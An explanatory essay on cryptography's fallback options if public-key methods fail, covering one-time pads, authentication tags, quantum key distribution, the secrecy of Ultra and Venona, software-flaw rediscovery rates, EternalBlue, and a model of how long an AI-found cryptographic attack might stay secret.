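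The proof relies on Alice and Bob being able to share a secret only through values that both have looked up. After each message, the eavesdropper uses everything sent so far to work out how likely it is that Alice or Bob has looked up each value, then looks up every value for which that probability is at least, say, 1 in 100n. Alice and Bob make only 2n lookups between them, so on average there can be at most about 2n × 100n = 200n² such values. Any single value that the eavesdropper skips is very unlikely to be one they share. The difficulty is that Alice's lookups and Bob's are not independent, since each responds to the other's messages.

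The theorem counts only hash lookups, allowing the eavesdropper unlimited other computation. It also treats the hash function as a black box, though a protocol might use a real hash function's internal workings. So it doesn't prove that strong key agreement is impossible in Minicrypt. But a stronger protocol would need more than the difficulty of reversing a hash, and the known ways to get more rely on problems like factoring and lattice problems, which are no longer hard to solve in this scenario.

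Barak and Mahmoody note that an eavesdropper with a quantum computer could break Merkle's original protocol in about n lookups, which removes the users' advantage. Gilles Brassard and colleagues later designed a version that even a quantum eavesdropper would need nearly n^1.5 lookups to break. A quantum search would also roughly halve the effective length of symmetric keys, so the key servers should use 256-bit keys.

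### If no hard problems remain

Schneier finds it unimaginable that symmetric encryption could fail completely, because ciphers like AES are "nonlinear muddle" with little structure to exploit, and designers can always add more rounds and longer keys. This is a good argument that attacks on a cipher's structure won't break all symmetric encryption, but it is weaker against a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, which could find the key without exploiting a weakness in the cipher.

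A one-time pad would still work. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the number 429, and both have the same sheet of random digits, which begins 753. Alice adds the two numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries, and sends 172. Bob subtracts 753 in the same way and gets 429. An eavesdropper who tries all 1,000 possible pads will get all 1,000 possible messages. With the pad 367, for example, 172 would mean 815. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security because it depends on what the attacker has seen, and no amount of computing can break it.

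The pad must be as long as all the messages combined, and Alice and Bob must never reuse any part of it. Its digits must come from a physical source of randomness, since software that stretches a short seed into a long pad relies on some problem being hard to solve. Schneier considers pads unusable outside niches, because they replace the easy problem of designing a cipher with the much harder one of delivering and guarding keys. Cheap storage has made them somewhat more practical for people who can meet. A one-terabyte drive would cover about four years of continuous phone calls at 64,000 bits per second, but only about 18 days of video at 5 million bits per second.

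Pads hide a message but don't stop anyone from changing it. If 429 is a payment in dollars, an attacker who adds 5 to the first digit of 172 turns it into 672, which Bob decrypts as 929. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a way to detect such changes that doesn't depend on a hard problem. In a simple version, Alice and Bob share two secret numbers, a and b, and Alice sends a tag along with the message:

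tag = 4a + 2a² + 9a³ + b, keeping the remainder on division by 101

If a is 7 and b is 30, the sum is 3,243 and the tag is 11. An attacker who changes the message must also work out how the tag should change, which depends on a. Any particular change to the message and tag passes Bob's check for at most three of the 101 possible values of a, because a cubic equation of this kind has at most three solutions. With a prime near 2^128 in place of 101, an attacker who altered a 16-megabyte file would have less than one chance in 2^107 of success. Alice and Bob can keep using the same a but need a new 16-byte b for every message.

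Bob needs the same secret numbers to check a tag, so he could also have made it himself. He can trust the tag, but it wouldn't prove to a court that someone else made it, so it can't replace a digital signature. A phone maker that used tags to authenticate updates would need a separate secret key for every phone.

Secret sharing can help deliver the first keys. To send Bob the key 429, Alice could choose two random numbers, 583 and 207, and work out the third, 749, that makes the digits add up to 429 without carries. She could send one number by post, one by phone and one with a friend. Anyone who gets only two of them learns nothing about the key. Bob also needs all three, so losing one would stop him from recovering the key. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a scheme that avoids this problem by letting the sender choose how many pieces are needed, such as any three out of five. Secret sharing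 works only if the attacker can't watch enough of the routes, and two internet connections that look separate may share a cable.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses single particles of light to create a shared key. In the version that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, using one of two settings at random. Bob measures each photon using a setting he also picks at random. They then announce their settings and keep only the bits where the settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way has to guess the settings too. Half of the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gives Bob the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the kept bits disagree. If Alice and Bob compare 100 of the kept bits, an eavesdropper who measured every photon has about one chance in three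 trillion of causing no errors.

This assumes that Alice is really connected to Bob. An attacker in the middle could carry out one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, so Alice and Bob must authenticate their announcements. They can do that with Wegman–Carter tags if they already share a short key. QKD can then extend that key, but it can't authenticate two parties who don't already share one.

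If hash functions survived, hash-based signatures could provide the authentication instead. Two strangers with the right equipment could then agree on a secret key without public-key encryption. An attacker who broke the signature scheme years later still couldn't recover that key.

The French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies argue in their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (2024) that QKD suits only niche uses. It needs expensive hardware that can't go into a phone. Commercial systems reach about 100 kilometres, and longer links need relay stations that each have access to the key. Anyone who disturbs the line can stop the exchange. Researchers have also broken several QKD systems by exploiting physical faults in the devices. Most links are too slow to supply a one-time pad, so users put the key into a cipher such as AES, and security again depends on a problem being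 hard to solve.

Britain takes a similar view. The NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies* rules out support for QKD in government or military systems. In June 2026, the British government published the consultancy Technopolis's *Quantum key distribution research report*, which found broad agreement that QKD is unlikely to become a dominant or standalone technology.

The agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers, so part of their case against QKD would disappear if post-quantum cryptography failed. QKD would then compete mainly with couriers. A link that produced 100,000 secret bits a second would take two and a half years to deliver as much key as one courier with a terabyte drive. QKD might still be worth the money on a short, fixed line that constantly needs new keys, such as between two data centres in the same city.

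### What people would lose

The greatest loss would be private contact between strangers. Today a source can write privately to a newspaper, or a patient to a foreign clinic, without first agreeing on a secret key. Without public-key encryption, the two sides would have to meet, find a route nobody was watching or go through an intermediary they both trusted.

Anyone can now set up a website and get a certificate that browsers around the world will accept. If hash functions survived, certificates could still show who ran a site, but a private visit would require a key server where both the site and the visitor had registered. The server's operator could refuse to register a site it disliked. If no hard problems remained, anyone could forge public certificates.

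People would also have to trust intermediaries with the content of their messages. Signal's servers can't read the messages they carry, but a key server's operator could read people's messages, and a government could order it to.

| Service | If hash functions survive | If no hard problems remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile calls | Existing SIM cards keep working | Phones need stored pads |
| Office logins | Kerberos keeps working with shared keys | Staff collect pads and tag keys in person |
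| Software updates | Hash-based signatures | A separate secret for every device |
| Banking for existing customers | Keys from a branch or by post | Pads from a branch |
| Shopping at an unfamiliar website | A bank or phone company supplies the key | A trusted intermediary relays the order, using pads |
| Anonymous tips to a newspaper | A meeting, or puzzles for short-lived secrets | A meeting or several separate routes |

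If hash functions survived, mobile networks would be the natural place to start restoring private connections, because they already share keys with their customers. A phone company could supply session keys for connections between its customers and their banks, and a phone could pass a key to its owner's computer. Banks and employers could restore private connections next, since they can check people's identity in person. Small online shops would take longer, because each would have to register with a server that its customers also used.

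If no computationally hard problems remained for cryptography to rely on, the first services to return would be those with a few fixed users and little data, such as diplomatic messages and payments between banks. A bank that only needed to stop forgery would use 16 bytes of key for each payment, so a one-terabyte drive of keys would be enough for more than 60 billion payments.

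## Keeping codebreaking secret, from Ultra to Venona

A one-time pad is secure only if its users never repeat a page. In 1942 the Soviet Union printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages, and the American government kept what it learned from them secret until 1995. Britain kept a much larger secret during the Second World War, when it was reading messages encrypted with Enigma, the main German cipher machine. Both cases are well documented, so they are good evidence of how a government can use a break for years without revealing it, and of the drawbacks of doing so.

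### How Britain protected Ultra

Enigma was a cipher machine that looked like a typewriter and scrambled each letter with rotating wheels and a plugboard. Operators changed the settings every day, choosing from about 1.6 × 10^20 possibilities. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Codebreakers built on this work at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London that had roughly 10,000 staff by the end of the war. Ultra was the name for intelligence from Enigma and other high-grade Axis ciphers.

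Germany could cut off Ultra intelligence by changing its Enigma machines. In February 1942 its navy gave the Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth wheel, apparently as a general precaution, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months.

At first, British officials disguised the decrypts as reports from a spy called Boniface, but some officers ignored the reports because they distrusted spies. Stewart Menzies, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, sent Churchill important decrypts in buff boxes that only the prime minister opened. Even Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, did not know what was in them, according to Gilbert (2008). But Richard Aldrich's *GCHQ* describes day trips to Bletchley Park on which Menzies showed off the work to other senior people.

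Group Captain Frederick Winterbotham set up special liaison units to deliver Ultra to commanders in the field (Macfilos, 2021). A unit officer showed each message to the commander or one of a few approved staff, then took it back and destroyed it. People who knew about Ultra were not supposed to go anywhere the enemy might capture them.

Britain was slow to trust the Americans with Ultra. According to Defense Media Network, Bletchley Park's staff thought the Americans were amateurs and remembered Herbert Yardley, an American codebreaker whose 1931 book had revealed that the United States was reading Japanese diplomatic messages. On 17 May 1943 the two countries agreed to cooperate fully. In March 1944 General George Marshall told General Eisenhower that American field commands would receive Ultra through the same liaison units.

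The strictest rules limited what commanders could do with Ultra. They were not supposed to attack a target they knew about only from Ultra unless the enemy could explain the attack some other way. Before the British attacked a convoy taking supplies to North Africa, they normally sent a reconnaissance plane for the ships' crews to see. After they once sank a convoy in fog, when no plane could have spotted it, they reportedly sent congratulations to an imaginary agent in Naples, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

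Such rules could also hinder a defence. General Bernard Freyberg had decrypts of the German plan before the invasion of Crete in May 1941, but did not move enough troops to Maleme, the airfield where the attackers broke through. His son later argued that the Ultra rules had forbidden him to do so. Other historians think Freyberg misread the decrypts and expected the main attack to come by sea.

### Why Germany did not find out

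German naval commanders suspected several times that somebody was reading their messages. Their investigators thought Enigma had too many settings for anyone to break it, so they blamed spies, radar or captured documents. But the codebreakers did not have to try every setting. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, for example, so they could quickly rule out most of the possible positions of a guessed phrase in a message. The reconnaissance flights helped protect the secret because they gave German officers an explanation they already found easy to believe.

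John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union. Germany may have remained unaware of the codebreaking partly because Cairncross was spying for one of its enemies.

The British government kept the Enigma break secret for almost thirty years after the war, probably in part because other countries still used similar machines. Historians therefore wrote about the war without one of its most important sources. Gustave Bertrand, a French officer, described the break in 1973, but Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made it famous in 1974. Macfilos quotes someone who declined to review the book because it sounded like "sensationalist nonsense", and says many people who had kept the secret resented its publication.

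Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that figure, but the ten months when Britain could not read U-boat messages give some idea of how much it stood to lose.

### The Coventry story

Winterbotham's book also gave rise to the famous story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry on 14 November 1940 to protect Ultra. According to the International Churchill Society, Winterbotham, writing entirely from memory, said that a decrypt named the city at three o'clock that afternoon. He claimed he immediately telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries.

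Gilbert, Churchill's official biographer, checked the story against Air Ministry and Cabinet papers. By 12 November, decrypts had revealed a large raid called Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Air intelligence listed five possibilities, all in London or the south-east. A captured German pilot had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts had newer information pointing to London and doubted his account. On the day of the raid, Churchill read in a summary that the target was probably near London.

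Churchill set off for the country that afternoon, but after reading a new message in the car he turned back to be in London for the expected attack. According to Colville's diary, he waited on the Air Ministry roof that night for bombers that did not come.

When German radio beams showed that the target was Coventry, the Air Ministry sent bombers to attack the airfields the raiders were using, kept fighters over the city and called in fire engines from surrounding towns. The raid still killed 507 civilians. A week earlier, Churchill had ordered stronger anti-aircraft defences for Coventry. By then the city had five times as many guns per head as London, though that measure favours small cities.

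The documents from the time are much better evidence than a memory more than thirty years old, even if an official biographer might be expected to defend Churchill. The Week's *History detective* reached the same verdict, although its author had heard the story from people at the top of American intelligence. The supposed motive is also weaker because Britain could have cited the beams to explain a warning to Coventry, without revealing that it had broken Enigma.

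### The *Chicago Tribune* after Midway

The United States had similar secrets in the Pacific. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Washington did not send the commanders there decrypted Japanese requests for the positions of ships moored in the harbour. Historians still argue about whether sharing them would have changed anything. Six months later, American codebreakers had read enough of JN-25, the main Japanese fleet code, to warn the navy of an attack on Midway.

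On 7 June 1942, just after the battle, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the plan in advance, and gave details of the Japanese force. A government memo published by the National Security Archive (1942) traces the details to a secret naval dispatch. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been travelling on a navy ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2007), the paper's managing editor rewrote the story, attributed it to naval intelligence and added a false Washington dateline. On 5 July the broadcaster Walter Winchell told listeners that "intercepted messages" had twice changed the fate of the world.

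The government's reaction drew more attention to the story. President Roosevelt wanted Marines to occupy the newspaper's building, according to History News Network. In August a federal grand jury began considering espionage charges. Time magazine pointed out that the Japanese already knew where their own ships had been. It also noted that the government would not say what secret the paper had revealed, which left readers to guess.

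The navy would not tell the jurors what the damage was, because that would have meant telling them about the codebreaking. The jurors declined to indict anyone. The records stayed sealed until late 2016, when petitioners won a three-year court case (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017).

The Japanese navy introduced a new version of JN-25 that August, and some American officers blamed the newspaper. But the navy changed the code regularly, and the codebreakers later read the new version too. War History Online's *A Chicago Tribune Reporter Revealed the US Had Cracked Japan's Naval Code* concludes that Japan never learned of the break. If so, the United States was lucky, since both its security rules and its attempt to punish the leak had failed.

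### How the codebreakers read Venona

Venona was the last of several code names for the American project to read Soviet telegrams. The project was possible because the Soviet Union had used some one-time pad pages twice. Suppose one clerk uses the pad digits 753 to turn the message 429 into 172, and another uses the same digits to turn 385 into 038. An eavesdropper who subtracts 038 from 172 digit by digit gets 144, which is also the difference between the two original messages, because the pad cancels out. If the eavesdropper guesses that the first message is 429, the second must be 385, and the guess is probably right if both make sense.

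The real work was much harder because Soviet clerks first used a codebook to turn words into four-digit numbers. The codebreakers had to find two telegrams that used the same pad page, remove the pad digits and then work out what the code numbers meant. Benson and Warner (1996) say in *Venona*, a joint NSA and CIA history, that the KGB's printers made the duplicate pages for unknown reasons in early 1942, a time of great strain. The printers bound the copies into separate pads, often with different page numbers, so a trade official arranging a shipment and a KGB officer reporting on a spy could use the same page without knowing it.

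Gene Grabeel began sorting the Soviet telegrams on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. That autumn Richard Hallock found that the trade messages used duplicate key pages. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and colleagues extended the method to a system that turned out to be the KGB's. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

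NSA's *Venona*, an internal history, counts how many KGB messages the codebreakers could translate, often only in part.

| Route and year | Messages sent | Translated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Moscow, 1942 | about 1,277 | 23 | 1.8% |
| New York to Moscow, 1943 | about 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| New York to Moscow, 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| New York to Moscow, 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |
| Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 2,338 | 36 | 1.5% |

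The New York figures add up to about 15% over four years. That was enough to identify important spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, and Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group stealing military technology. NSA's *Venona Story* puts the total for all routes at about 3,000 translations.

### How Moscow learned about Venona

The Soviet Union heard early that Americans were working on its ciphers. In 1944 a White House aide apparently told Soviet contacts that the United States was about to break one. On 1 May the KGB changed how its clerks marked the starting point in the one-time pad, which made the codebreakers' work easier. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic and meant to satisfy worried superiors.

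A better source was William Weisband, a Russian speaker who joined Arlington Hall's Russian section in 1945 and had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934. Weisband helped colleagues with translation and watched Gardner extract the list of atomic scientists. The FBI learned of him through Venona decrypts, which led its agents to an aircraft worker, Jones Orin York. In April 1950, York told them that Weisband had been his KGB contact. According to Benson (1995), Weisband had identified himself to York by producing the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. The government never charged Weisband with espionage, but a court sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury.

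Weisband could do little harm to Venona itself, because the Americans already had copies of the telegrams. He probably did much more damage to current codebreaking. During 1948 the Soviet armed forces, police and industry stopped using every cipher system that the Americans were reading. *The Korean War* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) calls this perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history.

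The evidence that Weisband caused the changes is strong but circumstantial. In an October 1948 study, the US Navy found no clear sign of a leak and thought the changes could be ordinary security improvements. In 1962 a KGB defector described a valuable agent in an American cipher service who had served a short jail term around 1950 and had a link to Alexandria, where Weisband was born. Benson wonders whether this description fits Weisband too well.

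The link CrimeReads draws between the loss and America's failure to foresee the North Korean invasion in June 1950 is weaker. Before the war, only two half-time codebreakers and one linguist were working on North Korean messages. When analysts went back through the unread intercepts in 1952, they found nothing that would have warned of the invasion.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, had official access to Venona. As Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington from autumn 1949 to 1951, he received summaries of the translations and sometimes visited Arlington Hall. In October 1949 Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. In May 1951 the British diplomat Donald Maclean escaped to the Soviet Union as investigators were closing in on him.

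### What Americans were not told

Soviet intelligence learned of Venona before some American officials did. The army told the FBI in 1947, when its British colleagues already knew, but the CIA was not formally briefed until August 1952, more than a year after Philby had left Washington. Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone briefed President Truman, who publicly dismissed a major spying allegation as a "red herring" and always maintained that wartime espionage had been insignificant. He may have made decisions about the loyalty of federal employees without the best available evidence.

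Agencies also failed to coordinate. In late 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime spy agency, bought Soviet cipher material from Finnish officers. The secretary of state objected, and the White House ordered the agency to return the material to the Soviet embassy. Arlington Hall had been attacking Soviet ciphers for almost two years, but there is no record that it received copies. In 1947 a grand jury was hearing a former courier's claims about Soviet spies. At the same time, army codebreakers were reading messages that supported those claims, but they did not know about the hearings.

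Prosecutors could not use the decrypts in court. The FBI had identified Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, through Venona, but at her trial an agent attributed the original suspicion to a "confidential informant". Appeal courts overturned both her convictions. Investigators also identified Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed on atomic secrets, but the government never prosecuted him, probably because it would have had to reveal its source.

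On 1 February 1956 a senior FBI official, Alan Belmont, circulated an analysis of whether prosecutors could use the Venona messages. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* later uncovered this analysis. Secrecy was one obstacle to using the messages in court. Another was that defence lawyers would have had plenty to challenge, because many translations had gaps and linking a code name to a person often depended on inference.

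The public argued about Soviet spying without this evidence. Some people suspected the government of leaving known spies at large, and others suspected it of inventing them. Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited the confusion to accuse federal workers on flimsy grounds. Benson and Warner accept that secrecy had a "political and social price", but consider it reasonable while war with the Soviet Union seemed possible.

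That defence is convincing for the first few years. The Soviet Union may not have known which agents the Americans had identified, and investigators were still following leads. But by the early 1950s American officials had good reason to think that Moscow knew about the project, so continued secrecy mainly kept the evidence from their own public. NSA ended the work on 1 October 1980 and released the first translations in July 1995, largely because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pressed for their release, according to History News Network.

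### Breaking a shared cipher

Ultra and Venona were attacks on ciphers that other countries used. Britain sent its own most sensitive messages with a different machine, so keeping quiet about Enigma did not expose those messages. But a country that kept quiet about a practical attack on a widely used public-key method would leave its own people, banks and hospitals at risk unless it also replaced the method.

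During the war, German codebreakers were reading Britain's Naval Cypher No. 3, which carried messages about Atlantic convoys. Decrypted German messages helped reveal this, and the Admiralty replaced the cipher in June 1943. Unlike those who maintain a method built into billions of devices, it could do so quietly, by issuing new books to a limited number of ships and offices.

It is also harder to invent a cover story for a repair than for an attack. A reconnaissance plane could explain why the British had found a convoy. The threat from quantum computers is a reason to replace elliptic curves, but it does not explain a sudden rush to drop one key size, like the rush in December 2026.

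A short algorithm would also be easier to steal than Ultra. A spy at Bletchley Park could have told Germany that Britain was reading Enigma, but could not have supplied the radio stations, hundreds of codebreaking machines and thousands of staff that the work required. Most of the staff knew only a small part of the work. A thief who copied a few pages describing a practical attack might be able to use it at once, and would also have good reason to keep it secret.

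Another country would have needed copies of the Soviet telegrams to repeat Venona, but a rival's AI system may need only published mathematics to find a weakness in a public cipher.

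## How long a withheld discovery stays secret

A withheld discovery can stop being secret in four main ways: someone else makes it independently, a thief copies it, an insider reveals it, or outsiders infer it from how its keepers behave.

Hints about AI companies' work on cryptography have already emerged, both from insiders and by inference. On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the subjects Chen named included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, which cover most of public-key cryptography. Valsorda then read the NSA's guidance as pointing more narrowly to 256-bit elliptic curves. By 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific,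 as Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. They did not reveal the method, but anyone looking for it could use them to decide where to start.

### How often people find the same software flaw

The best data on rediscovery concern software. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Their report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, treats the group as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. For those still secret, they used a statistical method that medical researchers apply to patients still alive when a study ends.

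RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that one exploit seller thought the average was closer to one year.

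Ablon and Bogart estimated a yearly rate by dividing the period into one-year intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of the group's flaws that had become public, removed those flaws, and carried the rest forward along with any new ones. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over all 14 years, the share was 40%.

The 5.7% rate is probably too low even for this collection. At that rate the average flaw would last more than 17 years, whereas an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of roughly 14%. A median gives little weight to the worst years, and a flaw the group found in November had only weeks to become public before the year's count.

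In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted how often different people reported the same flaw to a software maker. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that was just 2 of 57 flaws, and OpenSSL's records list only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers. An earlier version of the study gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had filed of its own reports.

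The rates for the three larger programs are two to four times RAND's, mainly because the studies tracked different flaws. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often compete for the same rewards with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. RAND's group kept flaws for use in attacks, and its collection probably contained more that were hard to find. RAND also counted a flaw only if it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two finders reported.

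The timing differs too. Hardly anyone reports a flaw after the software's maker has patched it, so Herr and colleagues could see only rediscoveries made while the maker was preparing a patch. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of these came within a month of the first report. The rediscovery rates would presumably be higher if makers left flaws unpatched for a full year. Herr and colleagues reject RAND's 90-day rediscovery rate as far too low, and point out that only about 127 of the flaws in RAND's data had accurate dates.

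Governments care most about a rival finding the same flaw and keeping it secret, but neither study measures this. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that RAND's rate could overstate this risk if rival agencies look for flaws in different places. The rate could also understate the risk, because RAND would have counted a flaw as still secret even if Russia had quietly found it.

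### The mathematical record

Mathematical secrets are too rare to give a rate, but a few cases have firm dates. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote an internal report arguing that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ellis had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in November 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out what the public knows as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but he did not write it up until August 1976. GCHQ disclosed this work to the public in December 1997, weeks after Ellis died.

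Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences between the encrypted results that appear more often than chance would produce, which reveal parts of the key. IBM's designers knew the technique by 1974, while working on the DES cipher, and the NSA asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990.

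| Discovery | Made in secret | Made in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years |

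Using Merkle's student proposal of 1974 as the public date would cut the first gap to less than five years.

DES contained a clue to IBM's secret. Biham and Shamir found that it resisted their attack surprisingly well, and that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. This suggested that the designers had known about the attack, and one of them, Don Coppersmith, confirmed it in 1994. The tables had been public since 1975, but outsiders could not recognise their significance until they had discovered the attack themselves.

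These gaps are an unreliable guide to how long a discovery would stay secret today. The table leaves out any discovery that an agency is still keeping secret, which makes secrets seem to last less time than they do. But very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, which may have made the gaps longer than they would be now. Three of the four discoveries were ways to build cryptography, and an agency has less to gain from hiding those than from hiding an attack.

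### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Windows sometimes had to convert a list of file attributes from an old format to a new one. When it corrected the recorded length of the list, it changed only half of the number, so it could copy more data than would fit in the memory it had set aside. An attacker could use the overflow to take full control of a computer without a password or any action by its owner.

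Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The NSA reportedly then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, on 14 April. It isn't publicly known how the group got it, so an outsider could have stolen it or an insider could have leaked it.

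On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 hospital and other trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the spread that day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

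NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered companies through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread through their networks using stolen passwords and two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites both attacks as reminders that criminals can use the same unpatched flaws as spies. But NotPetya could also use the stolen passwords to infect patched machines, so the withheld flaw caused only part of its roughly $10 billion in damage.

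The NSA seems to have lost exclusive use of some of these tools before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, and suggested that the group had copied them from an attack the group observed. Herr and colleagues also note that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leaked collection, though five is too few to estimate how often such flaws are found independently. Each use of a software exploit risks letting someone copy it, because the attacker sends it to the victim's computer, whereas decrypting recorded traffic sends the victim nothing.

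### A simple model of exclusivity

Suppose each of k searchers has the same chance h of making the discovery in any given year, and their searches are independent. The chance that none of them has made it after t years is

(1 − h)^(kt)

The table applies this to repairs that take one, five and ten years. A year might be enough for browsers and large websites, while industrial equipment could need ten.

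| Yearly chance per searcher (h) | Searchers (k) | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 3 | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5.7% | 1 | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 5.7% | 3 | 84% | 41% | 17% |
| 5.7% | 10 | 56% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 20% | 3 | 51% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10 | 11% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

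RAND's 5.7% figure already covers everyone who might make a flaw public, so it applies to the k = 1 row. The rows with more searchers show what would happen if several rivals each had that chance separately.

Keeping a discovery secret until the repair is finished is a reasonable bet in most rows of the table if the repair takes one year, but usually not if it takes ten. With ten searchers, a 90% chance that nobody else finds it within five years would require each searcher's annual chance of finding it, h, to be about 0.2%.

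The model assumes that searchers are independent. If all ten used the same methods and always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one. It also assumes that the keeper knows h. Suppose there are three searchers and the discovery is equally likely to be hard (h = 1%) or easy (h = 20%). The chance that it stays secret for five years is the average of 86% and 4%, or about 45%. Using the average h of 10.5% would wrongly give 19%. If the secret does last five years, the discovery was almost certainly the hard kind and the secret will probably last longer, but a keeper often can't tell whether it has lasted.

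The calculation also leaves out theft and leaks. With three searchers who each have a 1% chance per year of making the same discovery, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 86%. A 5% yearly chance of theft or a leak would lower that to 67%. Public warnings and other hints would raise h, each searcher's yearly chance of making the discovery.

### What AI changes

AI makes it harder to assume that h, each searcher's yearly chance of making the discovery, and k, the number of searchers, stay constant. If h starts at 2% and doubles every year as models improve, the chance that the secret lasts five years with one searcher is 49%, compared with 90% if h stays at 2%. With three searchers and the same doubling, the chance falls to 12%. AI also makes k depend less on how many people have the right expertise and more on how many can run a capable model.

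Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can calculate the time between their separate discoveries. If both found the same weakness, RAND's rate looks far too low for AI laboratories. Two independent searchers, each with a 5.7% chance per year of finding a particular weakness, would both find it in the same year only about once in 300 years. The two companies read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and build similar models, so their searches may be less independent than the formula assumes, although rival laboratories elsewhere would share most of the same advantages.

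Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures reduce the risk of theft and the number of the companies' own customers and staff who search for such attacks. They don't affect foreign laboratories, which the companies cite as a reason to migrate quickly.

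With AI, the keeper can also estimate h by experiment, which GCHQ could not do. A company could take a model about as good as its rivals', run it many times without hints, and count how often it finds the weakness. If the model succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, a rival that made 100 similar runs would have about a 95% chance of finding the weakness. The test would miss approaches that only the rival's model would try, and the company would have to protect the results as carefully as the original discovery.

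### Speculation that the NSA already knew

Some people suspect that the AI companies rediscovered an attack the NSA already had, but no public document confirms this. Speculation about what the NSA knew goes back to August 2015, when the agency announced its plans for post-quantum cryptography. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes examined the theories prompted by the announcement's odd wording and timing, including some about elliptic curves.

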